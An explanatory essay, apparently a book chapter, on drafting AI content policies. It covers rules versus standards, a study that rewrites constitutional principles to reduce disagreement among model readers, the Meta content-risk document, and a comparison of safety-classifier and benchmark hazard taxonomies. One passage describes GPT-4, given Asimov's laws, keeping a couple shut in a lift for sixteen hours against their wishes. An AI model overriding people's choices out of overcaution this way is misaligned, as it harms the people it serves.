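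Even when we know why annotators disagree, whether any of them made an error can depend on a decision that nobody has made yet. The expert who considered American politics when reading the deportation tweet broke no instruction, and neither did the two who disregarded it. If a developer then requires annotators to consider political background, ignoring it will be a mistake from that point on. The earlier labels would still be useful because they show how some readers understood the rule without an explanation, which most users will never see.

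## Rewriting a rule so that its readers agree, and what that costs

A developer who wants annotators to agree about "Deport them all!" can, for example, prohibit every call to remove people of a given nationality from a country. Annotators then only have to recognise such a call, without weighing how hostile it is or guessing what its author meant. The new wording will probably produce more agreement, but it will also prohibit a demand that an occupying army go home.

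### Rules and standards

Lawyers would call the new wording a rule and the vaguer wording it replaced a standard. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers who write a rule decide how fast is too fast before anyone drives, while courts applying a standard decide afterwards. A rule therefore costs more to write and a standard costs more to apply, so rules make most sense for situations that come up often. Content moderation is one of these, because a platform can spread the cost of drafting one clause over millions of decisions.

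Language models weaken this argument, since a model needs about as little compute to apply a vague instruction as a precise one. But it may not apply the vague instruction well. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) summarises a study of whether chatbots judge reasonableness as people do. The chatbots did well in some areas, but the researchers also found "worrisome trends".

Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) describes the errors that precise rules produce. A rule picks out a feature that usually goes with the harm its author wants to prevent. A restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy customers will turn away a sleeping dog (over-inclusion) and admit a customer who shouts (under-inclusion). Schauer thought rules could be justified despite these errors, because people may reasonably accept some bad results in exchange for verdicts they can predict, particularly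 if they do not trust whoever would otherwise decide each case.

### Both errors in one clause

Suppose a developer starts with the standard "Do not demean people because of their nationality." Annotators disagree too often, so the developer replaces it with the bright-line rule "Do not produce a sentence that contains both a nationality and one of these 40 insults." The list includes "lazy", "dirty" and "stupid".

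| Sentence | Under the standard | Under the bright line |
|---|---|---|
| "The Irish are lazy." | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| "The claim that the Irish are lazy is false." | Allowed | Prohibited |
| "No sensible employer would hire an Irishman." | Prohibited | Allowed |
| "The Irish are late for everything." | Borderline | Allowed |

The last row shows that the developer benefits because annotators no longer argue about lateness. But the clause also blocks a harmless sentence that rebuts an insult and lets through a hostile one that uses no listed word (second and third rows).

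The developer could exempt sentences that deny the insult. This would allow the rebuttal, but it would also allow "It is false that the Irish are lazy, since lazy people at least turn up for work." Kaplow would blame these errors on the clause being simple, not on it being a rule. He pointed out that people often compare a simple rule with a complex standard, although a rule can be as complex as its author likes. A clause with 30 well-chosen exceptions might lead to few errors, but annotators would have to remember all 30.

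Higher agreement can come with more mistakes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that annotators applying the standard toss a coin for 100 items out of 1,000. If the developer later thought hard about those 100 items, it would find that each annotator had mislabeled about 50. If annotators instead applied a bright-line rule identically, but the rule gave the wrong label to 70 items, they would agree perfectly and each make about 20 more errors.

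### Fifty-six rules and a panel of models

Researchers at Princeton University have tried to automate the rewriting. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) focuses on constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. A model then judges which of two answers follows a principle better, and developers use those judgments for further training. If the judge reads a principle inconsistently, its judgments train the model towards conflicting behaviour.

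The paper opens with an example of how much a single word can leave to the reader's interpretation. The researchers gave GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human "come to harm", and asked it to operate a lift during a deadly epidemic. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors to protect them from infection. It was still refusing to let them out sixteen hours later in the scenario, although one of them was crying.

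To measure this kind of latitude, He and colleagues needed a set of readers whose interpretations were all defensible. They built two panels.

- The first consisted of five openly available language models from three families, with no instructions on how to interpret a rule.
- The second consisted of one model, Qwen2.5-32B, which read each rule in 12 different ways. The researchers adapted these readings from American legal theory and canons of interpretation. One told the model to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, and another to serve the rule's purpose even at the expense of the words.

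Each reader answered yes or no to whether a chatbot's response complied with a rule. The researchers scored disagreement by entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of answers is. If a share p of the readers answers yes, the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Like DELTA, the entropy score is 0 when all the readers agree and 1 when they split evenly, but it gives more weight to a lone dissenter. A four-to-one split among five models scores 0.72, and a three-to-two split scores 0.97. One dissenting reading out of 12 scores 0.41.

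The 56 rules came from the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in 2023. The responses came from a test set of 5,000 conversations drawn from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. To save computing costs, the researchers applied all 56 rules to only 1,000 conversations and used the full 5,000 for a few rules.

### Where the models disagreed

For 20 of the 56 rules, the five models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. The most disputed rule required a response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination, and the models disagreed on it in 94% of conversations. Its average entropy of 0.81 implies that somewhat more than half of these disagreements were three-to-two splits, so a single outlying model cannot explain the result.

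Vague words are probably only part of the reason. Most people use ChatGPT for ordinary tasks, and an answer that corrects a spreadsheet formula neither recognises nor denies anyone's right to equality. One model may label that silence a violation, while another labels the rule irrelevant. Anthropic's own wording was less prone to this problem because it was used to judge which of two responses did *more* to honour a principle. The researchers turned each comparison into a command beginning "Your response must". They also note that constitutional training includes no explicit check on whether a rule applies to the case.

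The two rules closest to a prohibited category, a ban on insulting or hateful responses and another on threatening ones, were among the five most consistent across the single model's 12 readings. But hateful answers are presumably rare in a random sample of conversations, and any reading of a hate speech rule will allow a harmless response such as a spreadsheet formula. A test on deliberately difficult items could produce a very different ranking.

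Which rules were most disputed also depended on the panel. The five models disagreed most about the equality rule, yet it was the most consistent of all 56 rules across the single model's 12 readings. The two panels had none of their five most disputed rules in common. Different models evidently apply different assumptions to a rule, and telling one model to read it narrowly or broadly does not reproduce those assumptions.

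### Prescribing how to read a rule

He et al. first tried to reduce disagreement without rewording the rules. They took the five rules that most divided the five models and told all the models to use the same method of interpretation. For a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, telling the models to follow the rule's purpose cut average entropy from 0.59 to 0.40. For a rule about being flexible and preferring human control, the same instruction made no clear difference (0.64 before and 0.66 after), but telling the models to treat anything unlisted as deliberately left out cut entropy to 0.43.

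Restricting the permitted methods can increase disagreement, although the researchers argue that in theory it never should, because it leaves fewer readings to choose from. If a response complies under ten of 12 readings, and a developer keeps only four, including the two under which it does not comply, a lopsided split becomes an even one. A developer would therefore have to test each instruction on each rule.

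### Rewriting five rules

For the rewriting experiment, He and colleagues used only the second panel, which was one model with 12 readings, and chose the five rules on which those readings differed most. A smaller model proposed new wordings in one of two ways. In the first, it was given three difficult conversations, wrote ten versions of a rule, and repeated the process from the version with the lowest entropy. In the second, the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward for agreement among the readings and 20% for staying close to the original text.

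| Original requirement for a response | Rewritten requirement | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 → 0.051 |
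| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 → 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 → 0.016 |

The reductions are large, and they held on 5,000 conversations that the rewriting model had not seen. An average of 0.265 could mean that one reading in 12 differed from the others in 64% of conversations. At an average of 0.027, that would happen in fewer than 7%.

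The first rewrite achieves this by changing what the rule requires. A neutral paragraph on the Roman slave trade does not discourage slavery, so it arguably breaks the original rule, but it plainly satisfies the new one. He et al. acknowledge this difference but accidentally swap the two versions in their discussion; their full list of rules confirms that "discourage and oppose" came first. The second and third rewrites also replace a duty to show respect with a ban on violating it, which makes the spreadsheet formula an easy case.

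The last two rewrites are harder to explain, since "prioritise actions that reduce" risks seems no more exact than "minimise" them. The new wording may lead every reading to the same answer for ordinary conversations. Entropy cannot distinguish a clear rule from one that nearly every response satisfies or nearly every response breaks. For example, "Your response must contain at least one word" would score zero because practically every response satisfies it.

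Seven people scored each new wording 1 if it mostly kept the rule's meaning, −1 if it substantially changed it, and 0 if they were unsure. The version about not promoting torture averaged 0.43. All seven accepted another version, which required a response to "explicitly condemn" torture, but the researchers selected the milder one because it produced the least disagreement among the model's readings.

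The first method had no reward for staying close to the original rule, and its rewrites sometimes strayed far from it. It rewrote the rule on long-term risks to require "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". This is much more precise, since almost anyone can tell whether a response contains a song, but the seven reviewers gave it an average score of −0.86.

A company could use the procedure to find wordings worth testing, provided that people who understand the rule's purpose review the results. The study gives less reason to expect the same gains for a hate speech clause, because its rules are broad principles and its readers are language models, with only one model in the rewriting experiment. Nobody has shown that the five different models, let alone human annotators, would agree more about the new wordings. Anthropic has also moved on from the 2023 text,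 publishing an 84-page constitution for Claude in January 2026, according to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026).

### Fair notice

The strongest legal argument for precision is that vague rules are unfair to the people who have to obey them. Under the American void-for-vagueness doctrine, courts can strike down a law that is too unclear to guide behaviour or to prevent arbitrary enforcement. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance against "annoying" assemblies on the pavement. People could not know how to comply, since what annoys one passer-by may not bother another, and a police officer could use the ordinance against anyone he disliked. A year later, the Court struck down a Jacksonville vagrancy law on similar grounds.

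The doctrine restrains only governments, so a company may write its terms as vaguely as it likes. But He and colleagues suggest that developers adopt something similar for AI principles, and the reasons behind the doctrine also apply to users, who can lose their accounts. Grimm (2026), in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, counted more than 20 million account suspensions and 10 million terminations a month in the European Union's database of moderation decisions for the second half of 2025. Meta accounted for the vast majority of both.

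Grimm also describes three personal encounters with moderation. In one, in July 2022, Grimm entered a prompt that mentioned the Pope into DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator. Grimm calls the moderation "exhaustively punitive". In all three cases, the company threatened to suspend the account. Under such a threat, a vague policy gives a cautious user reason to avoid many requests that the company would have allowed.

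Users can easily find the clause that applies to their post in a clear policy and still not know whether the post violates it. In October 2021, Grimm posted on Twitter that the heads of three oil companies should face capital punishment for genocide. Twitter's software removed the post within seconds and locked the account. The policy was specific and well written, and Grimm easily found the relevant clause, a ban on wishing serious harm on people. But the clause did not obviously settle whether hoping for a lawful sentence after a trial counts as wishing harm. Grimm raised this on appeal, in a form that allowed about as many characters as a tweet. Twitter rejected the first appeal without explaining why the argument failed, and did not answer the second.

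Precision also gives users notice only if they can read the precise part. If the developer in the earlier example kept its list of 40 insults secret, its annotators would know exactly which words were on it, but its users would have to guess.

There are still good reasons to leave a rule open. Hart thought that openness lets rule-makers wait until they can see what is at stake in a real case. He et al. add a political reason: people who disagree can all support a vague text because each expects it to mean what they prefer. A company's lawyers, engineers and policy staff might all approve "appropriate contexts" for erotica but never approve a list of them. He et al. argue that the value of openness depends on the institutions around it. Courts publish reasons, follow precedent and correct one another on appeal, so a vague statute can become clearer with use. They find no comparable safeguards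 in constitutional training, which makes vagueness riskier there.

### What happens when the details come out

Detailed rules can explicitly permit objectionable content that vague rules would leave unmentioned. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. It told staff and contractors which chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable, often through sample answers. It allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, although it prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

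The report caused an outcry, and American senators called for an investigation. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the examples about children were mistakes and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them. The passage on race was hard to reconcile with Meta's policy for its social networks, which prohibits unsupported comparisons of protected groups' intelligence.

One could take the episode as a warning against writing examples down. A short instruction to behave appropriately with children would have embarrassed nobody, and most annotators would have applied it more sensibly than the document's examples suggested. Once a sample answer is labeled "acceptable", annotators are expected not to reject it, even if they otherwise would have. Although the document included a caution that acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal or even preferable, a sample at the limit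 of what a company tolerates looks much like an endorsement when a newspaper prints it.

Still, critics objected mainly to what Meta permitted, and a vaguer rule would not have made that any better. The examples let outsiders see the decision and dispute it. With a vaguer document, chatbots might have produced the same conversations without anyone being able to tell whether Meta had approved them. The danger is that other companies will decide to write less down, which would protect them from criticism but make their annotators' work harder and their mistakes harder to trace.

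Long policies also affect the verdicts of the models that apply them. He et al. tested one rule at a time, but a real policy contains many. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) compared a model's verdict on a single rule with its verdict when the same rule was part of a larger set. In one example, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only a rule on regulated advice, but found none when it checked OpenAI's whole Model Spec, which includes that rule.

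The inconsistency was almost always toward leniency, and it grew with the number of rules for every model tested. A developer who adds clauses to make a policy clearer may therefore weaken enforcement of the existing ones. Prompting the models to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but clearer rules and further training of the judge model did. Replacing a vague clause with a clearer one of the same length is therefore safer than adding ten exceptions.

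### Precise policies and imprecise enforcement

Even a well-drafted rule produces predictable verdicts only if whoever applies it follows the text. In a case study of Facebook's hate speech moderation, Keydar and colleagues find that platforms' written policies increasingly consist of rules, but the AI systems that enforce them seem to behave as if they were applying standards. They warn that this gap makes enforcement less transparent, consistent and accountable.

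The gap can arise when a company enforces the rule with a classifier. The written clause may cover posts that attribute a listed trait to more than half of a group. A classifier trained on labelled examples typically gives the whole post a score, and the company removes posts that score above some threshold. The score may rise with a hostile tone or a topic that often appears in hateful posts, so two posts that the clause treats identically can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

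A trained classifier resembles a standard, because it weighs many considerations and none is decisive. But a person who applies a standard can usually give a reason that others can examine. Keydar and colleagues argue that AI systems instead generate vast networks of tiny rules that escape ordinary oversight, which they call "rules by the millions". These fit Kaplow's account of rules in one respect, since training fixes much of the classifier's behaviour before a post arrives. They differ from ordinary rules in that nobody at the company wrote them or can read them out to a user.

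The combination can leave a company with the disadvantages of both approaches, since its annotators have to apply a rigid text that misclassifies some items and its users still cannot predict the outcome. One possible advantage of imprecise enforcement is that a classifier may let through a harmless post that violates the wording of a badly drafted clause. A developer can check how closely enforcement follows the text by submitting pairs of sentences that sound alike but that the clause treats differently, such as "The Irish are lazy" and "The Irish are late for everything" for the invented clause on nationalities.

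## How hazard taxonomies differ between classifiers and benchmarks

A developer that enforces its policy with a classifier often uses one that another organisation trained. The classifier applies that organisation's hazard taxonomy, which lists and defines categories of harm. Researchers who test an assistant with an existing benchmark also adopt its taxonomy. A category called "hate" or "sexual content" in one of these taxonomies may not match the developer's policy or the category of the same name in another taxonomy.

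### Eight lists side by side

AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of researchers and engineers from companies and universities. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, define 12 hazards and describe acceptable and unacceptable chatbot answers for each. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), and kept the number of categories at 12, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*

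Three of the other systems are classifiers from large AI developers. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the categories for Llama Guard 4, and OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives those for the company's free moderation model. Alibaba's Qwen Team defines nine categories in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes a fourth classifier that is small enough to run on an ordinary processor.

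*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a draft of what became AILuminate and compares taxonomies, including those of the first version of Llama Guard and the benchmark HarmBench. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces the last system, a benchmark based on government regulation.

| System | Number | Categories |
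|---|---|---|
| AILuminate v1.1 | 12 | Violent crimes; non-violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons; hate; privacy; intellectual property; defamation; specialised advice; sexual content |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14 | The same subjects as AILuminate, with elections as a separate category, plus code interpreter abuse |
| OpenAI moderation | 13 | Harassment; threatening harassment; hate; threatening hate; illicit advice; violent illicit advice; self-harm; self-harm intent; self-harm instructions; sexual; sexual content involving minors; violence; graphic violence |
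| Qwen3Guard | 9 | Violent; non-violent illegal acts; sexual content or sexual acts; personal information; suicide and self-harm; unethical acts; politically sensitive topics; copyright violation; jailbreak (prompts only) |
| First Llama Guard | 6 | Violence and hate; sexual content; criminal planning; guns and illegal weapons; controlled substances; suicide and self-harm |
| HarmBench | 7 | Illegal activities; harassment and bullying; chemical and biological weapons or drugs; cybercrime; copyright violations; misinformation; general harm |
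| Classifier by da Cruz Filho and colleagues | 7 | Physical harm; hate and defamation; sexual content; self-harm; sensitive information; harmful advice; illicit acts |
| BabelSafe | Set separately for each language | Risk categories and rules from 17 regulatory sources |

The number of categories is a poor guide to how much a list covers. OpenAI's 13 categories cover only six subjects, most of which are divided by severity or by the kind of statement. Qwen3Guard has fewer categories but also covers copyright, personal information and political falsehoods.

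Some hazard lists are only defaults. Meta presents the Llama Guard 4 list as the categories on which it trained Llama Guard 3, and developers can replace the category descriptions with their own. Developers who do this depend on the model to follow the new text instead of what it learned in training.

### Categories that only some lists contain

Qwen3Guard has a category called "politically sensitive topics" that has no counterpart in AILuminate, Llama Guard or OpenAI's moderation model. It covers only deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures that are "demonstrably untrue" and risk deceiving the public or harming society, although its name suggests that it covers any discussion of a sensitive political subject. The definition could cover an invented scandal about a minister, but not an accurate account of a massacre that a government denies. A developer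 who sees only the category's name in the classifier's output could easily think both are violations.

This category partly overlaps with others. AILuminate's defamation category covers damaging falsehoods about living people, and Llama Guard's elections category covers incorrect information about how to vote. Neither would cover a false claim about a famine a century ago.

AILuminate and Llama Guard include a category for specialised advice, which OpenAI's and Qwen3Guard's lists do not. An answer that tells a user, without any warning, to put their savings into one company's shares is unacceptable under AILuminate but fits none of Qwen3Guard's nine categories. OpenAI's list also lacks categories for privacy, copyright and defamation, and HarmBench's lacks one for sexual content.

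A taxonomy can cover a type of content without having a separate category for it. The first Llama Guard had no category for child sexual exploitation, and Vidgen and colleagues matched the subject to its "criminal planning" category. Qwen3Guard's published definitions don't mention children, but its sexual category covers them because it includes any sexual description of a person. A developer using such a system can block the material but can't tell from the category that a child was involved.

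### One name with different scopes

Six of the seven fixed lists have a category for sexual content. Its scope varies widely, as the definitions from four of them show.

| System | What the category covers | What the definition expressly allows |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Pornography and "direct erotic chat" | Information about sex, clinical descriptions, encouragement of consensual sex |
| Llama Guard 4 | Depictions of nude adults, erotic descriptions, explicit depictions of sex acts | Nothing |
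| OpenAI moderation | Content "meant to arouse sexual excitement", promotion of sexual services | Sex education and wellness |
| Qwen3Guard | "Any sexual imagery, references, or descriptions featuring individuals" | Nothing |

The writer in Case C wants a brief, fairly explicit love scene. The scene violates Llama Guard's definition if it is erotic or shows a sex act explicitly, regardless of its literary purpose. Under OpenAI's definition, an annotator has to decide whether the writer means to arouse the reader or to advance the plot. AILuminate's annotators would have to decide whether one scene in a novel is pornography, a much higher threshold. Qwen3Guard's definition covers the scene. Read literally, it also covers an answer about how a couple should use a condom, since the answer refers to sex between people. The Qwen Team partly allows for such differences with a "controversial" label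 between safe and unsafe.

The definitions of hate differ in the same way. AILuminate prohibits answers that "demean or dehumanize" people on the basis of sensitive personal characteristics. OpenAI's category covers content that expresses, incites or promotes hate. In Llama Guard's definition, Meta also tells models not to perpetuate negative stereotypes. That instruction covers the joke in Case B about an ethnic group arriving two hours late to every wedding, however affectionate the joke is. The joke probably does not express hate in OpenAI's sense, and annotators applying AILuminate's definition could reasonably disagree about whether it demeans anyone.

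Protected groups also vary. Meta lists 11 protected characteristics, while OpenAI lists eight and leaves out serious disease, which Meta includes. Neither list includes age, which Vidgen and colleagues gave as an example of a protected characteristic in the MLCommons draft. An insult to old people as a group would therefore be hate under the draft. Under OpenAI's definitions it would be harassment, the category that covers hateful remarks about unprotected groups such as chess players.

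A single verb can change the scope of a hazard category. In AILuminate, an answer about violent crime is unacceptable if it would "enable, encourage, or endorse" the crime. Llama Guard's definition has "excuses" in place of "endorse". An answer saying that nobody should blame a 15-year-old bomber because he had been so thoroughly indoctrinated arguably excuses the crime but does not endorse it.

Llama Guard and AILuminate differ more clearly on medical advice. Llama Guard's definition prohibits all specialised medical, financial and legal advice, while AILuminate allows such advice if the answer includes a disclaimer anywhere. An answer about headache tablets that ends by suggesting a visit to the doctor can therefore be acceptable under AILuminate and a violation under Llama Guard. AILuminate's annotators do not check whether the medical information is accurate.

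Even one company's documents can define the same category differently. OpenAI's June 2026 document describes violent illicit content as illicit advice that also refers to violence or procuring a weapon. OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for developers, includes advice on procuring any weapon. Directions to a licensed shop that sells hunting rifles fit the second description but hardly the first, because they are not illicit. OpenAI's documentation for its guardrails software summarises the sexual category as "explicit or suggestive" content, without mentioning the content's purpose.

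These discrepancies need not affect how the moderation model labels content, because editing a web page does not retrain the model. But a researcher who copies a description into an annotation guideline will get different human labels depending on which page they copied from.

### The same text under different names

None of the seven fixed lists has a separate category for violent extremism. AILuminate and Llama Guard list terrorism as an example of violent crime. Qwen3Guard places extremism under "unethical acts", together with insults, stereotypes, defamation and much else. The first Llama Guard combined violence and hate in one category.

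A recruiting speech that praises a real terrorist group's dead fighters and asks young men to join, but describes no attack and gives no instructions, falls under different categories in AILuminate and Qwen3Guard. In AILuminate it is a violent-crimes violation because it encourages terrorism. In Qwen3Guard it is an unethical act. The definition of that category ends with behaviour that is unethical "while not illegal", which fits the speech poorly because the speech would be a crime in Britain.

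The speech is hard to place in OpenAI's list. If it demonises a religious or ethnic group, the hate category applies. If not, it may fit none of the 13 definitions, because it depicts no violence and gives no advice on committing illicit acts. A company whose policy forbids promoting extremism would need another classifier to enforce that clause.

MLCommons has also moved some content between categories. In the 2024 draft, "hate" included inflicting physical harm on a protected group, with genocide as an example, while "violent crimes" included mass violence, so a text that called for genocide could fit either. AILuminate now lists genocide and hate-motivated violence as violent crimes. A fall in the number of hate violations between the two versions might come entirely from this change.

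The draft had rules for some overlaps between categories. Encouraging the use of a chemical weapon counted as a violent crime, while helping someone create one fell under indiscriminate weapons. Violence against oneself counted as self-harm. Such rules make labels more consistent, but they are conventions, and another organisation can reasonably choose the opposite ones.

Category names matter little to a developer who only wants to block unsafe answers. AILuminate's annotators, for example, decide whether an answer is unacceptable under any hazard and do not have to say which one. The names matter when violations have different consequences. A company that sends extremist content to a specialist team but handles insults automatically would need another way to separate them if it used Qwen3Guard, which would label both "unethical acts".

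### Topic, intent and harm

Two taxonomies can share a category and still produce different labels because one applies it to the user's request and the other to the assistant's answer. A request can be labelled for its topic or for what the user seems to want.

| Exchange | Topic of the request | User's intent | Content of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent asks how extremists recruit teenagers and receives a general description | Harmful | Benign | Harmless |
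| A user asks how to build a bomb to hurt someone and the assistant refuses | Harmful | Malicious | Harmless |
| A man who wants to groom a boy asks which games 15-year-old boys like and receives a list | Innocent | Malicious | Harmless on its face |

The Qwen Team uses different tests for requests and answers. A request is a concern if it raises "potentially harmful topics" or is meant to elicit an unsafe answer. An answer is a concern if it delivers harmful information or advice. Qwen3Guard could therefore flag the parent's question for its topic alone and still pass the description that follows.

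AILuminate's annotators evaluate only the answer, using the request as context and a clue to the user's intentions. They also accept some answers because of how the content is presented. For instance, a character in a story may encourage a bank robbery, but the assistant may not do so in its own voice. This exception would help the novelist in Case A. The MLCommons draft went further and excluded violence against fictional characters from violent crimes, since the harm could not actually occur.

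Llama Guard can classify either a user's request or a model's answer. Meta's instructions require developers to leave out the answer when classifying a request, but to include the request when classifying an answer. Most of its definitions start from what "AI models should not create", which describes answers. Applying them to a request requires a slightly different test, such as whether the user is asking for forbidden content.

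OpenAI's self-harm intent category covers messages in which the speaker says they are hurting themselves or plan to. Such a message may need an urgent and kind reply, and a system that treated the flag as a violation might instead cut off someone in danger.

The third exchange in the table comes from Vidgen and colleagues, who note that either a predator or a parent buying a present might ask the question about games. They left such questions out of the draft benchmark and used only clear-cut requests that did not rely heavily on context. This made the test items easier to interpret, but the benchmark cannot measure how an assistant handles a question that is dangerous only because of who is asking.

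Researchers can also use a taxonomy written for answers to classify requests. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues based their categories on AILuminate, which judges answers, but trained their classifier on about 97,000 requests. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, sorts harmful requests using definitions that nearly all begin with "Responses that".

### Why developers draw different lists

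Some differences depend on the product being evaluated. AILuminate treats sexual content and specialised advice as contextual hazards, which can cause harm in some applications but not in others. Ghosh and colleagues note that a developer may want its model to be able to write sexual content, though the same ability would be unacceptable in an application for children. A company can therefore leave the sexual content category out of its evaluation. The physical and non-physical hazards are meant as a minimum for every model in every region, so an evaluation that omits sexual content still covers child sexual exploitation.

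Da Cruz Filho and colleagues left out code interpreter abuse because their system does not run code. OpenAI's moderation model has to serve many developers with different rules, which may explain why its violence category covers any depiction of death or injury. A war novel fits this definition, though few developers would forbid one. The label usefully describes such a text, but the developer has to decide how to handle it.

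A benchmark's format also limits which hazards it can cover. AILuminate examines one request and one answer at a time. MLCommons says it excluded hazards such as bias because they require longer context or repeated interactions. For example, a preference for men over equally qualified women might show up only across many job recommendations.

The amount of training data also affects which categories a classifier uses, because it needs enough examples of each to learn it. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues merged weapons and child sexual abuse into broader categories partly because public datasets contained too few examples. Self-harm examples were also sparse, but they kept the category separate because its examples did not combine well with those of any other.

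Law influences most of the lists. Vidgen and colleagues gave priority to harms widely recognised as crimes, to serious risks to society and to serious risks to individuals. The first criterion helps an international benchmark avoid relying on any one country's laws, but countries still differ on whether some acts are crimes. The draft listed prostitution, which is legal in some countries, among the sex-related crimes. AILuminate's list of examples no longer includes it.

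The BabelSafe benchmark starts from local regulation. Zhao and colleagues argue that general taxonomies miss risks that particular jurisdictions regulate, and that translated test items lose local expressions and meanings. They collected 17 regulatory sources from 13 jurisdictions to build the benchmark.

1. GPT-5 read each article or section in its original language and extracted rules relevant to safety.
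2. The researchers combined the rules from all the sources in a language into broad risk categories, with specific rules under each.
3. They generated requests that broke a rule and similar requests that did not, then made the requests harder by adding local institutions and professional language. They also generated safe and unsafe answers.
4. Five language models labelled every item against the relevant rule, and the researchers kept an item only if at least four agreed.

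The result has about 51,000 items in 13 language settings, including Arabic, Japanese, Turkish and two varieties of French, one of them Canadian. Each setting has its own categories, so a request can violate a rule in one setting when another setting has no corresponding rule.

The first two steps matter a great deal because regulations are not written as lists of forbidden content. An AI law may require a company to keep technical records, for example, and no classifier can check that by reading a conversation. Zhao and colleagues repeated the extraction five times for five languages and had two language models compare the versions. By that comparison, all the risk categories and 98.6% of the rules kept their meaning. This shows that the procedure is stable, though a model could misread a text the same way every time. Legal professionals and graduate researchers also compared the rules with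 the original texts and found that the rules followed the texts closely.

The agreement requirement removes some of the items most relevant to open texture. Zhao and colleagues designed the answers to lie near regulatory boundaries, but discarded every item on which the models split three to two. Human annotators checked a sample of the remaining items in each language, and their overall agreement with the labels averaged 81.6%.

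BabelSafe also ties law to language, although laws apply to places. Spanish speakers live under many legal systems, and a Turkish speaker in Berlin lives under German law. A developer can partly correct for this by giving its own rules to the larger of the two classifiers that Zhao and colleagues trained on BabelSafe, but the developer must first know where the user is.

Unlike BabelSafe, AILuminate applies the same policy in every locale. Abdelnasser and colleagues also used the same MLCommons categories throughout when they wrote 8,270 harmful requests in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. If a model behaves worse in Moroccan Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic, the categories cannot be the reason. In BabelSafe, a difference between a model's results in Turkish and Dutch could come from its command of the languages or from the different rules.

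A fixed list is therefore better for comparing languages, while a local list is better for checking compliance with local law. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledged that they had written their categories for English in a Western European and North American setting, and that the categories might not apply equally well elsewhere. Translating them does not solve this, because even with an Arabic word for "demean", annotators in Cairo still have to decide which remarks demean someone there.

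### The search for a common list

MLCommons has made the most sustained attempt at a common list. Vidgen and colleagues spent ten weeks on the 2024 draft, reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and interviewed 12 experts from civil society. They also compared the seven categories they had tests for with 17 other taxonomies. Four of these covered all seven categories and another seven missed only one, while the least complete missed five. (The published counts add up to 16 taxonomies, so one is unaccounted for.)

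The apparent near-consensus depends partly on a generous standard for what counted as a match. HarmBench's "illegal activities" was counted as a match for violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation, and its "general harm" for suicide and self-harm. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledged that some matches were imperfect and that broad categories make test results hard to interpret. The comparison is good evidence that most developers worry about the same subjects, but not that they would label the same text alike.

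One of the 17 was a taxonomy of company rules from Kevin Klyman's 2024 study *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*. It includes the glorification of violent extremism, erotic chats and hate speech, which a classifier can look for in a text. It also includes surveillance, unsolicited advertising and important decisions made without human involvement. These are uses, which often can't be identified from a single answer. A product description, for example, may be acceptable until someone sends it as mass unsolicited email. Part of a usage policy would therefore need other methods even if every company accepted the same content taxonomy.

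Several organisations have adopted MLCommons' list, usually with changes. According to NVIDIA's page on Meta's Llama Guard 4, the model's categories are based on the MLCommons taxonomy, with code interpreter abuse added. The other 13 correspond to those in MLCommons' 2024 draft. MLCommons later moved elections into specialised advice, reducing its own list to 12, while Meta's list kept elections as a separate category.

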